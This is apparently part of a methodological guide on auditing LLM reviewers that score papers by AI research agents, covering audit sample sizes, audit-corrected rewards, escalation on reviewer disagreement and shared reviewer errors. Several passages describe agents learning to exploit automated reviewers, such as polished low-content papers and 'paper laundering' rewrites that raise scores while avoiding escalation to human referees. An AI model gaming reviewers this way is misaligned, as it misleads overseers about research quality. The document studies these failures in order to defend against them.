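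The audits have to cover the same agent and period as the scores they correct. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, warns that the correction can deteriorate if the human-labelled items come to differ from the rest. Audits from January may therefore be of little use for correcting the scores of papers from June.

Correcting one system's review scores with audits of another system's papers can be worse than not correcting them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that marked other models' exam answers as right or wrong. On an accuracy index where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect marking, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma 3's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Correcting Gemma's and Qwen's scores with the same error rates could make the better model look clearly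 worse. A developer comparing two versions of a research agent should therefore audit papers from both.

### How little a weak reviewer saves

Automated scores are supposed to reduce the number of audits. Whether they do depends on $\sigma_g$, which follows from the spread of the two kinds of score and their correlation $\rho$:

$$\sigma_g^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_h^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_h$$

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with one referee's. If both sets of scores have the same variance, $\sigma_g^2$ is 1.16 times $\sigma_h^2$. The corrected mean would need 16 percent more audits than a plain average of the referees' scores, so the developer would do better to ignore the automated scores.

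The remedy is to give the automated scores less weight. With bars for averages, the weighted version is

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{h}_A + \lambda\left(\bar{a}_{\text{all}} - \bar{a}_A\right)$$

If the audited papers have lower automated scores than the agent's papers in general, the sample was probably weak, and the formula raises the referees' average a little to compensate. A weight of $\lambda = 1$ gives the corrected mean above, and $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the automated scores. The best weight is $\rho\,\sigma_h/\sigma_a$, which replaces $\sigma_g^2$ in the variance with $\sigma_h^2(1-\rho^2)$. At a correlation of 0.42, that is 0.82 times $\sigma_h^2$, or about 18 percent lower than without the automated scores.

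The table shows how many audits, combined with automated scores, match the precision of 100 referee scores alone. It assumes equal spreads and a very large number of automated scores.

| Correlation with one referee | Audits, unweighted | Audits, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.42 | 116 | 82 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 64 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 36 |

The unweighted version does better when automated scores vary less than referees' scores, as they often do. At a correlation of 0.42, the unweighted version beats ignoring the automated scores if the spread of those scores is less than 84 percent of the spread of the referees' scores. But the weighted version is never worse if the weight is right, and a developer can estimate the weight from earlier audits.

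Adding more automated scores doesn't remove this limit. In Kim's example, automated scores explain 70 percent of the variance in human ratings, a correlation of about 0.84. With 2,000 automated scores, 65 human ratings then give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. By the same formula, the developer would need 168 human ratings if the correlation were 0.42.

Most of the shortfall is due to disagreement among referees. At the ceiling of 0.64 calculated earlier, even a perfect reviewer would save only 41 percent of audits. Savings can be larger on tasks where people agree more. When Divekar combined 30 human labels for the relevance of search results with 60,000 automated judgments, the standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50. Matching that with human labels alone would have taken about 48 of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrected automated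 judgments are more precise than human labels alone only for some combinations of the judge's accuracy and the true average.

### How many papers to audit

Suppose a developer knows what the average gap used to be and wants to test whether it has grown by $\delta$ points. For a one-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting the growth, the number of audits is

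$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\sigma_g^2}{\delta^2}$$

The table uses a gap spread of 1.5 points. Its last column is for a developer who must also estimate the old gap from audits.

| Growth in the gap | Audits, old gap known | Audits in each period, old gap unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14 | 28 |
| 0.5 points | 56 | 112 |
| 0.25 points | 223 | 446 |

These figures assume a single test at the end. A developer who wants to test after every audit needs an anytime-valid test, such as the betting test for the fixed set.

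The weighted correction helps here too. The average gap is the average automated score, which the developer knows almost exactly, minus the average referee score. If the two sets of scores have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.42, estimating the average referee score with the best weight reduces the number of audits needed from 56 to 40.

For a given number of referee reports, it is better to get one report on each of many papers than several on each of a few. At NeurIPS in 2014, a single referee's strictness and personal opinion had a combined variance of 1.51. If the same holds for audits with one referee each, that variance would account for two-thirds of the variance in the gaps. Using three referees per paper would cut the number of papers from 56 to 31 but raise the number of reports from 56 to 93. Getting one report per paper is better only when the developer wants an average,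 because one report is a poor guide to an individual paper.

An average is also a poor way to find rare disasters. If 5 percent of papers have a fatal flaw that the automated reviewer misses, and each of these has a gap of 5 points, the average gap rises by only 0.25 points. Detecting that takes at least 223 audits. Finding one example takes far fewer. If a share $f$ of papers have a fatal flaw and referees recognise it with probability $d$, the chance that $n$ audits find at least one is

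$$1 - (1 - fd)^n$$

If $f$ is 5 percent and referees always recognise the flaw, the developer needs 59 audits for a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once. If referees recognise it only half the time, the developer needs 119. When $f$ is 1 percent, the developer needs 299 audits even if referees always recognise the flaw.

If 59 audits find no fatal flaw, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of papers have one that referees would recognise. Some flaws can't be detected from the paper's text, so auditors may also need the agent's logs or independently recomputed results. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also stress this need in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*.

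### Audits inside the reward

So far the audits only measure the gap. A developer who trains the agent on automated scores can also use the audits to correct the reward. Let $A_i$ be 1 if referees read paper $i$ and 0 if they don't, and let $p$ be the probability of an audit. The corrected reward is

$$r_i = a_i - \frac{A_i}{p}\,(a_i - h_i)$$

An unaudited paper keeps its automated score. If a paper is audited, its automated score is reduced by the gap between that score and the referees' score, divided by the audit probability $p$. Dividing by $p$ makes up for similar papers that were not audited. On average the reward equals the referees' score, so the agent gains nothing in the long run from papers that only the automated reviewer likes.

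However, this reward is noisy. If a paper has an automated score of 7, a referee score of 5 and a 5 percent chance of being audited, its reward is 7 without an audit and 7 − 2/0.05 = −33 with one. The average is exactly 5, but the standard deviation is 8.7 points, about the full length of a scale from 1 to 10.

A developer can reduce the noise by first subtracting the average gap from earlier audits, $\hat{g}$, and using audits to correct only what is left:

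$$r_i = (a_i - \hat{g}) - \frac{A_i}{p}\,(a_i - \hat{g} - h_i)$$

This reward is still correct on average if the developer fixes $\hat{g}$ before the draw. If gaps average 2 points with a spread of 1.5, the typical noise from the audits falls from 10.9 points to 6.5. Raising the audit probability to 20 percent reduces it to 3.

Even at 6.5 points, training would need many papers to learn anything from the referees. If the referees' scores also have a spread of 1.5, detecting a half-point difference between two versions of an agent would take about 2,200 papers from each. At a 5 percent audit rate, that is roughly 111 audits per version, in line with the table above. The correction therefore preserves the information in the audits but can't add to it.

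It also works only with training methods that respond in proportion to the reward. CycleResearcher trained on pairs of the best-scored and worst-scored of three papers. At a 5 percent audit rate, 86 percent of these sets of three would contain no audited paper, and the automated reviewer alone would determine the order. In the other 14 percent, a reward of −33 would have the same effect as a reward of 1, since both put the paper last.

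Limiting extreme rewards, a common way to keep training stable, causes a similar problem. If the developer replaces every reward below 1 with a 1, the average reward for the paper in the example rises from 5 to 6.7, which restores most of the incentive to exploit the reviewer.

### Agents4Science

The largest published set of expert scores for papers by AI systems comes from a conference whose organizers did not select papers for audit at random. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues held the conference online in October 2025 and describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). Every paper had an AI system as its main author, usually with human co-authors.

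The organisers used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as reviewers. They revised the models' instructions using anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and ICLR 2025, aiming to raise the correlation between the models' scores and the average human scores. All three models then used the same instructions and a scale from 1 to 6.

The conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. The three models reviewed the remaining 253. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4, without seeing the automated reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers after considering both kinds of review.

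| Reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average absolute difference from experts, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The models' averages differ by almost 2 points on the same papers, although all three had gone through the same calibration. This can happen because a correlation stays the same if one reviewer adds 2 points to every score. Gemini was a poor guide to the experts' opinions. Its scores differed from theirs by 2.73 points on average, more than half the largest possible difference of 5. In one review, Gemini called a paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or the results cherry-picked.

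Sending only the best-scored papers to experts was a sensible way to run a conference with limited reviewing time, and it shows how experts rated the papers that the automated panel passed. But experts didn't rate the other 174, so nobody can tell how many good papers the panel rejected. The experts' average score and the average gap between their scores and the panel's are also unknown for all 253 papers as a whole.

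The panel probably looks more generous on the 79 papers than it was on the whole pool, because papers chosen for their high panel scores are more likely to be ones the panel overrated. If the panel's average and an expert's score had the same mean, the same spread and a correlation of 0.42, the panel's top 79 of 253 papers would lie about 1.13 standard deviations above the mean on the panel's scores, but only 0.48 on the experts'. The panel would appear to overrate papers by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, even though its average gap across the whole pool was zero.

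Weighting can't repair this, because the correction divides by the probability of an audit, and for 174 papers that probability was zero. If the organisers had also sent a random 17 of the 174 to experts, they could have counted each of those papers about ten times and estimated the average for all 253. If the experts' scores had a spread of 1 point, the estimate would have been accurate to about a third of a point.

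Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to avoid random human audits in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. They used pairs of chatbot answers for which people had confirmed some of an automated judge's preferences and left the rest unchecked. Their method represents each preference as a direction in a numerical space and reverses the unchecked preferences that point away from the confirmed ones, which improved agreement with people.

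The method assumes that real improvements point in similar directions and the judge's mistakes don't. This is risky for a research agent, which may learn to imitate the features of good papers without their quality. The confirmed examples can't be used to test this assumption because they contain no mistakes.

### Auditing decisions made on automated scores alone

A developer might keep every paper that scores 8 or more, discard everything below 5, and send the rest to referees. The referees would then never check the scores that the developer trusts most. If the agent learns to get an 8 for bad papers, no referee will see those papers.

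In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) analyses the same problem for software companies. A company releases a change to its product if an automated evaluation strongly favours it and drops the change if the evaluation strongly disfavours it. It tests the remaining changes on randomly chosen users. Schultzberg proves that the results of these tests, however many the company runs, are compatible with any failure rate from 0 to 100 percent among the changes released without a test. The remedy is to test a random share of the changes that the company would otherwise release on the automated evaluation alone.

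Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes per round and accepts a 10 percent risk that a released change does no good. From round seven, the largest gains on the automated evaluation were associated with worse results for users. Without audits, the company kept releasing about 19 changes per round, and 31 percent of them were failures. A statistical monitor on the ordinary user tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs, which was lower than its false alarm rate before the problem began.

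When 40 percent of the releases were audited, the same kind of monitor detected the problem in 96 percent of runs, typically three or four rounds after it began. That is about 27 audits, which suggests that a modest number can be enough when they cover the right releases. However, this was a simulation of one severe failure, and a milder one would take longer to detect.

Archives of refereed papers can mislead for a related reason. If the papers reached referees only after passing an automated screen, a developer who uses them to estimate the relation between automated and referee scores may get the wrong answer. In Schultzberg's version of this problem, the automated evaluation actually explained 60 percent of the variation in outcomes, but a standard correction for measurement noise gave an estimate of 100 percent after screening. Because selection can make an automated reviewer look perfect,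 a developer should record how each paper came to be refereed.

### Adaptive audits

Papers should have a higher chance of being audited if their referees' scores are harder to predict. Suppose that after taking the automated score into account, referees' scores have a spread of 1 point for half of the papers and 2 points for the other half. Auditing the less predictable half twice as often gives the same precision as auditing both halves equally, with about 10 percent fewer audits.

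The developer rarely knows these spreads in advance. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, present a method that learns them along the way. In terms of papers, it works as follows:

1. Audit at a constant rate until there are at least 30 referee scores.
2. Use them to predict the referee score of each new paper, $m_t$, and how far the true score is likely to be from the prediction.
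3. Set the paper's audit probability, $p_t$, in proportion to that uncertainty, but never below a fixed minimum.
4. Make the draw, update the estimate of the average referee score, and repeat from step 2.

The estimate is built from the quantity

$$m_t + \frac{A_t}{p_t}\,(h_t - m_t)$$

which has the same form as the corrected reward. Dividing by $p_t$ makes up for the uneven sampling, so the average is right even when the predictions are bad. A betting argument turns these quantities into a range for the true average that stays valid however often the developer looks, and the developer can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough.

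Gao and colleagues tested the method on yes-or-no and three-way labels, not on papers. They used 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers to estimate how often a language model agreed with people. Narrowing the range around that estimate to 10 percentage points took about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best rival method. In simulations, the ranges stayed valid when the automated judges were all biased in the same direction and when they all failed on the same 8 percent of items.

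Part of that saving comes from using the labels better, not from choosing better items to label. When Gao and colleagues kept everything else the same in a simulation, adaptive audits needed about 10 percent fewer labels than uniform ones. Choosing items on which the automated judges disagreed was markedly worse than choosing uniformly. In this simulation, disagreement between judges was a poor substitute for uncertainty about the human label.

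Kim finds similarly modest gains from auditing two groups of items at different rates. If automated scores explain 60 percent of the variance in one group and 30 percent in the other, the saving is barely 2 percent. If they explain 80 and 10 percent, the saving is at most 12.9 percent.

Even these gains may not carry over to a research agent in training. Gao and colleagues assume that the items keep coming from the same population, but the agent's papers change as it learns. The predictions may rate a kind of paper as safe just before the agent learns to exploit it. The minimum audit probability keeps the estimate unbiased within each period, but if it is 1 percent, a single bad paper audited at that probability counts a hundred times, which makes the estimate very unstable. A developer with a few dozen audits should probably give every paper the same chance of being audited.

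## Escalating papers on which automated reviewers disagree

In a random audit, referees spend much of their time on papers that the automated reviewers scored sensibly. Escalation sends referees only the papers whose scores look doubtful, usually because the automated reviewers disagree.

### The procedure

1. Several automated reviewers score the paper without seeing one another's scores. They are usually different models, though a developer can also run one model several times.
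2. The developer subtracts each reviewer's average score on a calibration set, so that a constant difference in leniency doesn't count as disagreement.
3. A rule turns the scores into one measure of doubt, such as the difference between the highest and the lowest, or the reviewers' confidence in their verdict.
4. If the doubt exceeds a threshold, the paper goes to referees. Otherwise the automated verdict stands.

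Step 2 is easy to forget. At Agents4Science, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores averaged almost 2 points above GPT-5's on a six-point scale. A rule that escalated every paper whose two scores differed by at least 1.5 points would probably have sent most submissions to referees, mainly because Gemini's scores were lenient.

The simplest way to choose the threshold is by budget, for example by escalating the most doubtful 10 percent of papers. But this doesn't show how many of the remaining verdicts are wrong. A developer who wants those verdicts to agree with people at a certain rate needs human labels.

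### Setting the threshold from human labels

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops selective evaluation, in which a language model gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold. The paper applies this method to pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot answers, not to academic papers. The model had to pick the better item in each pair, and a pick counted as correct if most human annotators agreed with it.

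Models tend to be overconfident, so Jung and colleagues measured confidence indirectly. They showed the model five examples of one annotator's past choices, asked which of two new answers that annotator would prefer, and repeated this for five annotators. Confidence is the average probability the model gave to the winning answer, which is low when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4-turbo on one set of chatbot answers, the typical difference between confidence and actual agreement with people fell from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with random labels already reduced the difference to 0.113, so most of the improvement didn't come from imitating real people.

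They set the threshold as follows:

1. Collect human verdicts on about 500 pairs from the same source as the pairs to be judged.
2. Start with a very high threshold. Count the labelled pairs on which the model is confident enough to give a verdict, $n$, and the number of those verdicts that people disagree with, $k$.
3. Calculate the highest true rate of disagreement that could plausibly have produced so few disagreements:

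$$R^+ = \max\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

4. Lower the threshold in small steps, and stop before $R^+$ exceeds the rate of disagreement that the developer will tolerate, $\alpha$.

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n, R)$ is the number of disagreements in $n$ verdicts if the true disagreement rate is $R$, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the procedure fails. Suppose a developer wants 85 percent agreement and accepts a 10 percent risk. If 100 labelled pairs pass a threshold, that threshold is good enough when people disagree with at most 10 of the verdicts. Eleven is too many, even though 11 percent is below 15 percent, because a model with a true disagreement rate of 15 percent has a greater than 10 percent chance of 11 or fewer disagreements.

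Jung and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate of at least $1-\alpha$. They tested this with a target of 85 percent agreement on real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They randomly divided the data into labelled and new pairs 1,000 times.

| Method | Pairs that received a verdict | Runs that reached the target |
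|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence taken at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set without a safety margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models, threshold set as above | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The 91 percent is consistent with a 10 percent risk of failure. Without the safety margin, as in the third row, the threshold is the lowest one at which disagreement on the labelled pairs stays below 15 percent, and it misses the target on new pairs almost half the time.

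"Escalate" in the title means passing the pair to a stronger model, not to a person. Mistral-7B judged first, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the pairs on which Mistral's confidence was too low, and GPT-4-turbo judged those still unresolved. All three models are long out of date. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence was also too low, the pair got no verdict, which happened for 37 percent of pairs at the 85 percent target. A developer who adapts the method to papers would send such cases to referees.

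People also found these cases harder. Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each pair. On average, 90 percent of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the models had judged, but only 82 percent did on pairs the models had declined to judge. If the same is true of papers, escalation will send referees the papers on which they also disagree, and one report will often not be enough to determine a paper's score.

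### Later versions and their label budgets

Collecting enough human labels is a serious obstacle for papers, since 500 labels could require 500 papers with several referee reports each. Old conference submissions can supply these labels cheaply, but refereed papers by research agents are scarce. Even if people agreed with every verdict, a developer would need 22 accepted papers to establish 90 percent agreement at a 10 percent risk.

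Most of the 2026 versions improve the confidence measure but don't reduce the number of labels needed. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) keeps the budget of 500 and replaces the simulated annotators with a trained estimate of confidence. It reached its 85 percent target more reliably than the original on all four datasets tested. *SCOPE* (2026) also lets the user set an error level for comparisons of two answers, and uses a confidence measure designed to remove the judge's preference bias.

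In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used about 1,500 labelled items per test to handle choices among 5, 10 or 20 candidates, a problem like that of a developer who keeps the best of many drafts. With more candidates, a model's confidence became a poor guide to whether people would agree with its choice. They therefore used the labels first to find a shortlist that probably contained the human favourite, and let the model choose from it only if one candidate was clearly ahead. If the shortlist contains the favourite 95 percent of the time and the choice from it is right 95 percent of the time, the combined guarantee is about 90 percent.

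*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the fewest labels, about 100 for each new kind of task. JEV is a cheap commercial model that returns only probabilities, and its uncertain verdicts go to GPT-6. In a live test on two new sets of questions, the combination was exactly as accurate as GPT-6 alone, but JEV had to pass on 74 percent of the pairs. If people had taken GPT-6's place, they would have had to judge all of those pairs. Li and colleagues also aimed only to lose no more than two points of accuracy relative to GPT-6, which is a more modest goal than guaranteeing agreement with humans.

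*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small set of verdicts that people have confirmed, trains a model to predict which other verdicts people would agree with, and asks people to label the cases that remain unclear. The new labels then improve the predictions. In the paper's simulations, 160 of the 640 examples were confirmed at the start, so the method still needs a fair amount of human input before it can choose which cases to send to people.

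### When new papers differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* holds only if the new items come from the same population as the labelled ones. An agent's papers no longer meet this condition once the agent changes.

In an invented example, an automated reviewer gives confident verdicts on two kinds of paper. Referees disagree with 8 percent of those verdicts on ordinary papers and 60 percent on polished papers with little content. If such polished papers make up 2 percent of the labelled set, referees agree with 91 percent of the confident verdicts overall. The agent writing the papers then learns that polish is rewarded, and the share of these papers rises to 30 percent. Agreement drops to 76 percent, although the reviewer and its confidence threshold haven't changed. The reviewer is still confident about these papers, so they don't go to referees.

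Jung and colleagues tested a milder change. They took the labelled pairs from one group of chatbots and the new pairs from another, and the method still reached its target in more than 90 percent of runs. At the 85 percent target, it judged 55 percent of pairs instead of 63 percent. This is encouraging for a developer who moves to a similar agent, but nobody had trained the second group of chatbots to score well with the judges.

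JEV's confidence was worse at identifying its errors when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one, which suggests that polished writing is a danger. On such pairs, a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict 76 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent when the styles matched.

In principle, a developer can correct for a changed mix of papers by giving more weight to labelled papers of the kinds that have become more common. In the example, each polished paper would count 15 times (30 percent divided by 2 percent). But only 10 of 500 confident verdicts would be on polished papers, so the corrected figure would depend heavily on those 10. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require larger labelled samples. *CS-WCP* (2026) considers the case where the groups are known but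 their new proportions are uncertain.

Weighting the labelled papers doesn't help if the agent invents a kind of paper that the labelled set doesn't contain, or if referees start to judge a familiar kind differently. In either case, the developer needs human labels for the new papers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists both problems among the reasons a recalibrated judge can fail on new material, along with badly estimated weights and small samples.

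### Errors that automated reviewers share

Disagreement is useful as a warning only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose two automated reviewers each accept or reject a paper, and each is wrong with probability $e$. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e), \qquad P(\text{exactly one wrong}) = 2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$$

The table uses an error rate of 20 percent for each reviewer.

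| Outcome | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer wrong, paper goes to referees | 32% | 12.8% |
| Both wrong, paper passes | 4% | 13.6% |
| Both right, paper passes | 64% | 73.6% |
| Wrong verdicts among passing papers | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Among the papers that pass, the proportion of errors is more than twice as high for the correlated pair as for the other pair. Without referee reports, however, the correlated pair looks better, because its reviewers agree on 87 percent of papers instead of 68 and need less than half as much help from referees.

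Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. In a standard model of correlated errors (the beta-binomial), five reviewers with the same error rate and correlation would disagree on 26 percent of papers, which would go to referees. All five would be wrong on another 8 percent, which would not be escalated. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only about one paper in 3,000.

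The procedure in *Trust or Escalate* can expose errors that automated reviewers share, because it counts every accepted verdict that human labellers disagree with, whatever the cause. It misses kinds of error that don't occur in the labelled set.

An error correlation of 0.6 is plausible. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,000 answers and agreed on 91.6 percent. One author labelled all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 agreements. The published rates imply that both judges were wrong on about 5 percent of all answers, compared with less than 1 percent if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.5. The true value may be somewhat lower, since a mistake by the one human labeller could also look like a shared error.

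In the same figures, escalation was an efficient way to find individual errors. The human disagreed with DeepSeek on about two in five of the cases where the judges disagreed, but only about one in 18 of those where they agreed. A human label was therefore about seven times as likely to reveal an error when the judges disagreed.

Evidence from paper reviewing also suggests that models share errors. In an extreme case, Alharbi's two models overrated clear rejections by almost the same amount, so a rule based on disagreement would probably not have flagged most of those papers.

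Baumann and colleagues used stronger models, whose scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Some of the correlation between models could arise because both models' scores track quality. Two ICLR 2026 referees' scores correlated at only 0.18, so by the earlier formula for the ceiling, a model that correlates at 0.15 with one referee correlates at about 0.35 with the paper's underlying quality, $q$. Two such models should correlate at about 0.13 if quality were all they had in common. The rest of the 0.49 would come from scoring tendencies that the models share with each other but not with referees. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the sample was only 60 papers. If the true correlation with a referee were 0.3, quality could explain the whole 0.49.

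The written reviews were also alike. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews of the same paper were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.88 for the models and 0.81 for people. Part of this similarity is each model's own style, since its reviews of different papers were also unusually similar. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 22 percent of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1 percent.

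Their most worrying experiment for escalation tested what they call paper laundering, in which a language model is given a paper and an automated review of it and rewrites the text without running any new experiments. This cost about 25 cents per paper. Over 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, and every reviewer raised more scores than it lowered. The GPT reviewers tended to be more generous than Claude to text that GPT models had rewritten, which is consistent with self-preference. But if a rewrite raises all the scores by similar amounts, the reviewers disagree no more than before, so the rewrite doesn't cause the paper to be sent to referees.

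Kim and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of agreement among models with agreement among people. In their study, 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of papers. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 908 criticisms that two scientists had also rated. For significance, rated on three levels, Kim and colleagues report both raw agreement and AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

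| Raters compared | Raw agreement on significance | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two scientists | 60% | 0.44 |
| A model and a scientist | 54–65% | 0.43–0.55 |
| Two models | 85–89% | 0.83–0.88 |

Each model individually agrees with a scientist about as well as another scientist does, so the problem arises only when a developer treats several models as separate opinions. GPT-5.4 differed from the first scientist on 43 percent of criticisms but from Claude on only 11 percent. Disagreement between the two models would therefore flag at most about a quarter of the cases in which GPT-5.4 differed from the scientist, though this estimate is rough because the comparisons don't cover exactly the same criticisms. Many of those cases are not errors, since the scientists often disagreed with each other. The models also rated criticisms rather than papers, so the figures can't be used directly as correlations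 between paper scores.

Kim and colleagues also compared what reviewers criticised. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 21 percent of the possible pairings of their comments, compared with about 3 percent for two human referees. One AI reviewer raised 27 percent of a referee's points. If three AI reviewers had missed points independently, together they would have raised 61 percent, but they raised 46 percent. Referees' criticisms overlapped with an AI reviewer's hardly more than with each other's, so adding a person to a panel of models brings in more new criticism than adding another model.

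Using models from different companies is not a complete solution either. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which three other low-priced models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

### Making the reviewers agree

A developer whose automated reviewers often disagree may conclude that the reviewing instructions are unclear. Rewriting them until the reviewers agree would reduce escalations, but it may not improve the scores.

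In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this on news summaries, medical conversations and general dialogue. They divided each set of scoring instructions into clauses and had five models from three companies apply every clause to a small sample. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses that caused the most disagreement. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

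On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the five models by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement. The control edits had almost no effect. Agreement with human experts did not measurably improve, changing by −0.007 (95 percent interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

The clearer instructions may even have done slight harm. On all three datasets, the models agreed with people a little less after edits to the disputed clauses than after edits to random ones, though each difference could be due to chance. None of the datasets contained research papers, and clearer instructions could still help with those. A developer can find out only by comparing the new scores with referees' scores, because a fall in the number of disagreements is not evidence of improvement.

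### Using a model to check the referees

A language model can also be used to flag referees. *Position: Peer Review Should Be Calibrated via LLM Scoring* (2026), a proposal published at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from the complaint that referees who write similar comments often give very different numbers. The proposed system works like this:

1. A referee submits a written review and a score.
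2. A language model reads the strengths and weaknesses in the review and assigns the score that such comments would normally receive, called the anchor score.
3. The system subtracts the anchor score from the referee's score.
4. If the difference is large, the system asks the referee to justify the score or revise it.

For example, if a referee lists only small complaints but gives the paper a 3 when the anchor score is 7, the difference of −4 prompts a question. The referee may have a serious objection that the review doesn't mention, or may have misread the scale. The proposal has the model check only whether the score fits the text, and leaves the verdict on the paper to people. Its evidence comes from ICLR reviews from 2023 to 2025 and a simulation of the effect on past scores, not from a trial with referees.

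This could make referees' scores a cleaner reference, but also less independent. Models are poor at judging how much each criticism matters, so the anchor score may be too high for a review that contains one fatal objection among several compliments. If referees then raise their scores to avoid an argument, their scores will move towards the automated reviewer's, and the measured gap will shrink even if the automated reviewer has not improved. A developer who uses such a check should keep the original scores and calculate the gap from them. The revised scores can still help decide what to do with an individual paper.

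### Why escalated papers give a biased estimate of the gap

Escalation produces a steady supply of referee scores, and it is tempting to use them to estimate the average gap. Write $s$ for the share of papers that go to referees, $G_e$ for their average gap and $G_p$ for the average gap on the papers that pass. The true average is

$$G = s\,G_e + (1-s)\,G_p$$

Referees see only the escalated papers, so the developer measures $G_e$, which is off by $(1-s)(G_e - G_p)$ as an estimate for all papers. This error doesn't shrink as more escalated papers come in.

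Escalation can also hide a growing gap between automated and human scores. Suppose that 13 percent of papers go to referees and have an average gap of 0.5, while the rest have an average gap of 1.5. The average across all papers is 1.37. The agent then learns to write papers that all the automated reviewers overrate. Escalations fall to 8 percent and the gap on papers that aren't escalated rises to 2.5, so the overall average rises to 2.34. The developer sees only fewer disagreements and an unchanged gap of 0.5 on the papers that referees read, which both look reassuring.

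The developer can fix this by giving every paper some chance of reaching referees, even when the automated reviewers agree. For instance, the developer can send them all the disputed papers and a random 5 percent of the others. The average gaps in the two groups then replace $G_e$ and $G_p$ in the formula, which is the same as weighting each refereed paper by the inverse of its audit probability. Referees shouldn't know which group a paper came from, since knowing that a paper is disputed could affect their scores.

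*Damage Predicts Recovery* uses this design for answers instead of papers. Its human labeller checked every disagreement and about 9 percent of the agreements. On the disagreements alone, DeepSeek would seem right only three times in five, but after weighting it was right 91.4 percent of the time. The bias made the judge look worse than it was, whereas in the example above it makes the reviewer look better.

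The precision of the estimate depends on the random part of the sample. For example, 64 of 500 papers might go to referees because the automated reviewers disagree, along with 22 drawn at random from the other 436. If gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each group, the 95 percent margin of error for the average gap is about 0.55 points, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 22 random papers. Choosing all 86 papers at random would have reduced the margin to about 0.32 points. The 64 reports help correct the disputed papers' scores but add very little precision to the estimated average.

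The random draws also test whether the threshold still works. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* describes using labelled samples from new material in a similar way, to prove that an old calibration has failed. In the case above, if referees agree with the automated verdict on all 22 randomly drawn papers, the developer can be 90 percent confident that at least 90 percent of the passing verdicts would match the referees'. If the referees disagree with several, the developer should lower the amount of disagreement that triggers escalation, or stop relying on agreement between those automated reviewers.

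## How the gap grows as the research agent improves

Suppose an audit finds that automated scores are half a point higher than human scores on average, and the developer subtracts half a point from every automated score. The correction fits the papers the agent was writing at the time of the audit. But the agent keeps changing as the developer trains it to get the highest automated score. Some papers score highly because they are good, and others because the automated reviewer overrates them. As the developer selects more strongly for high scores, overrated papers can make up a larger share of the top-scoring ones.

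### Why harder selection can make papers worse

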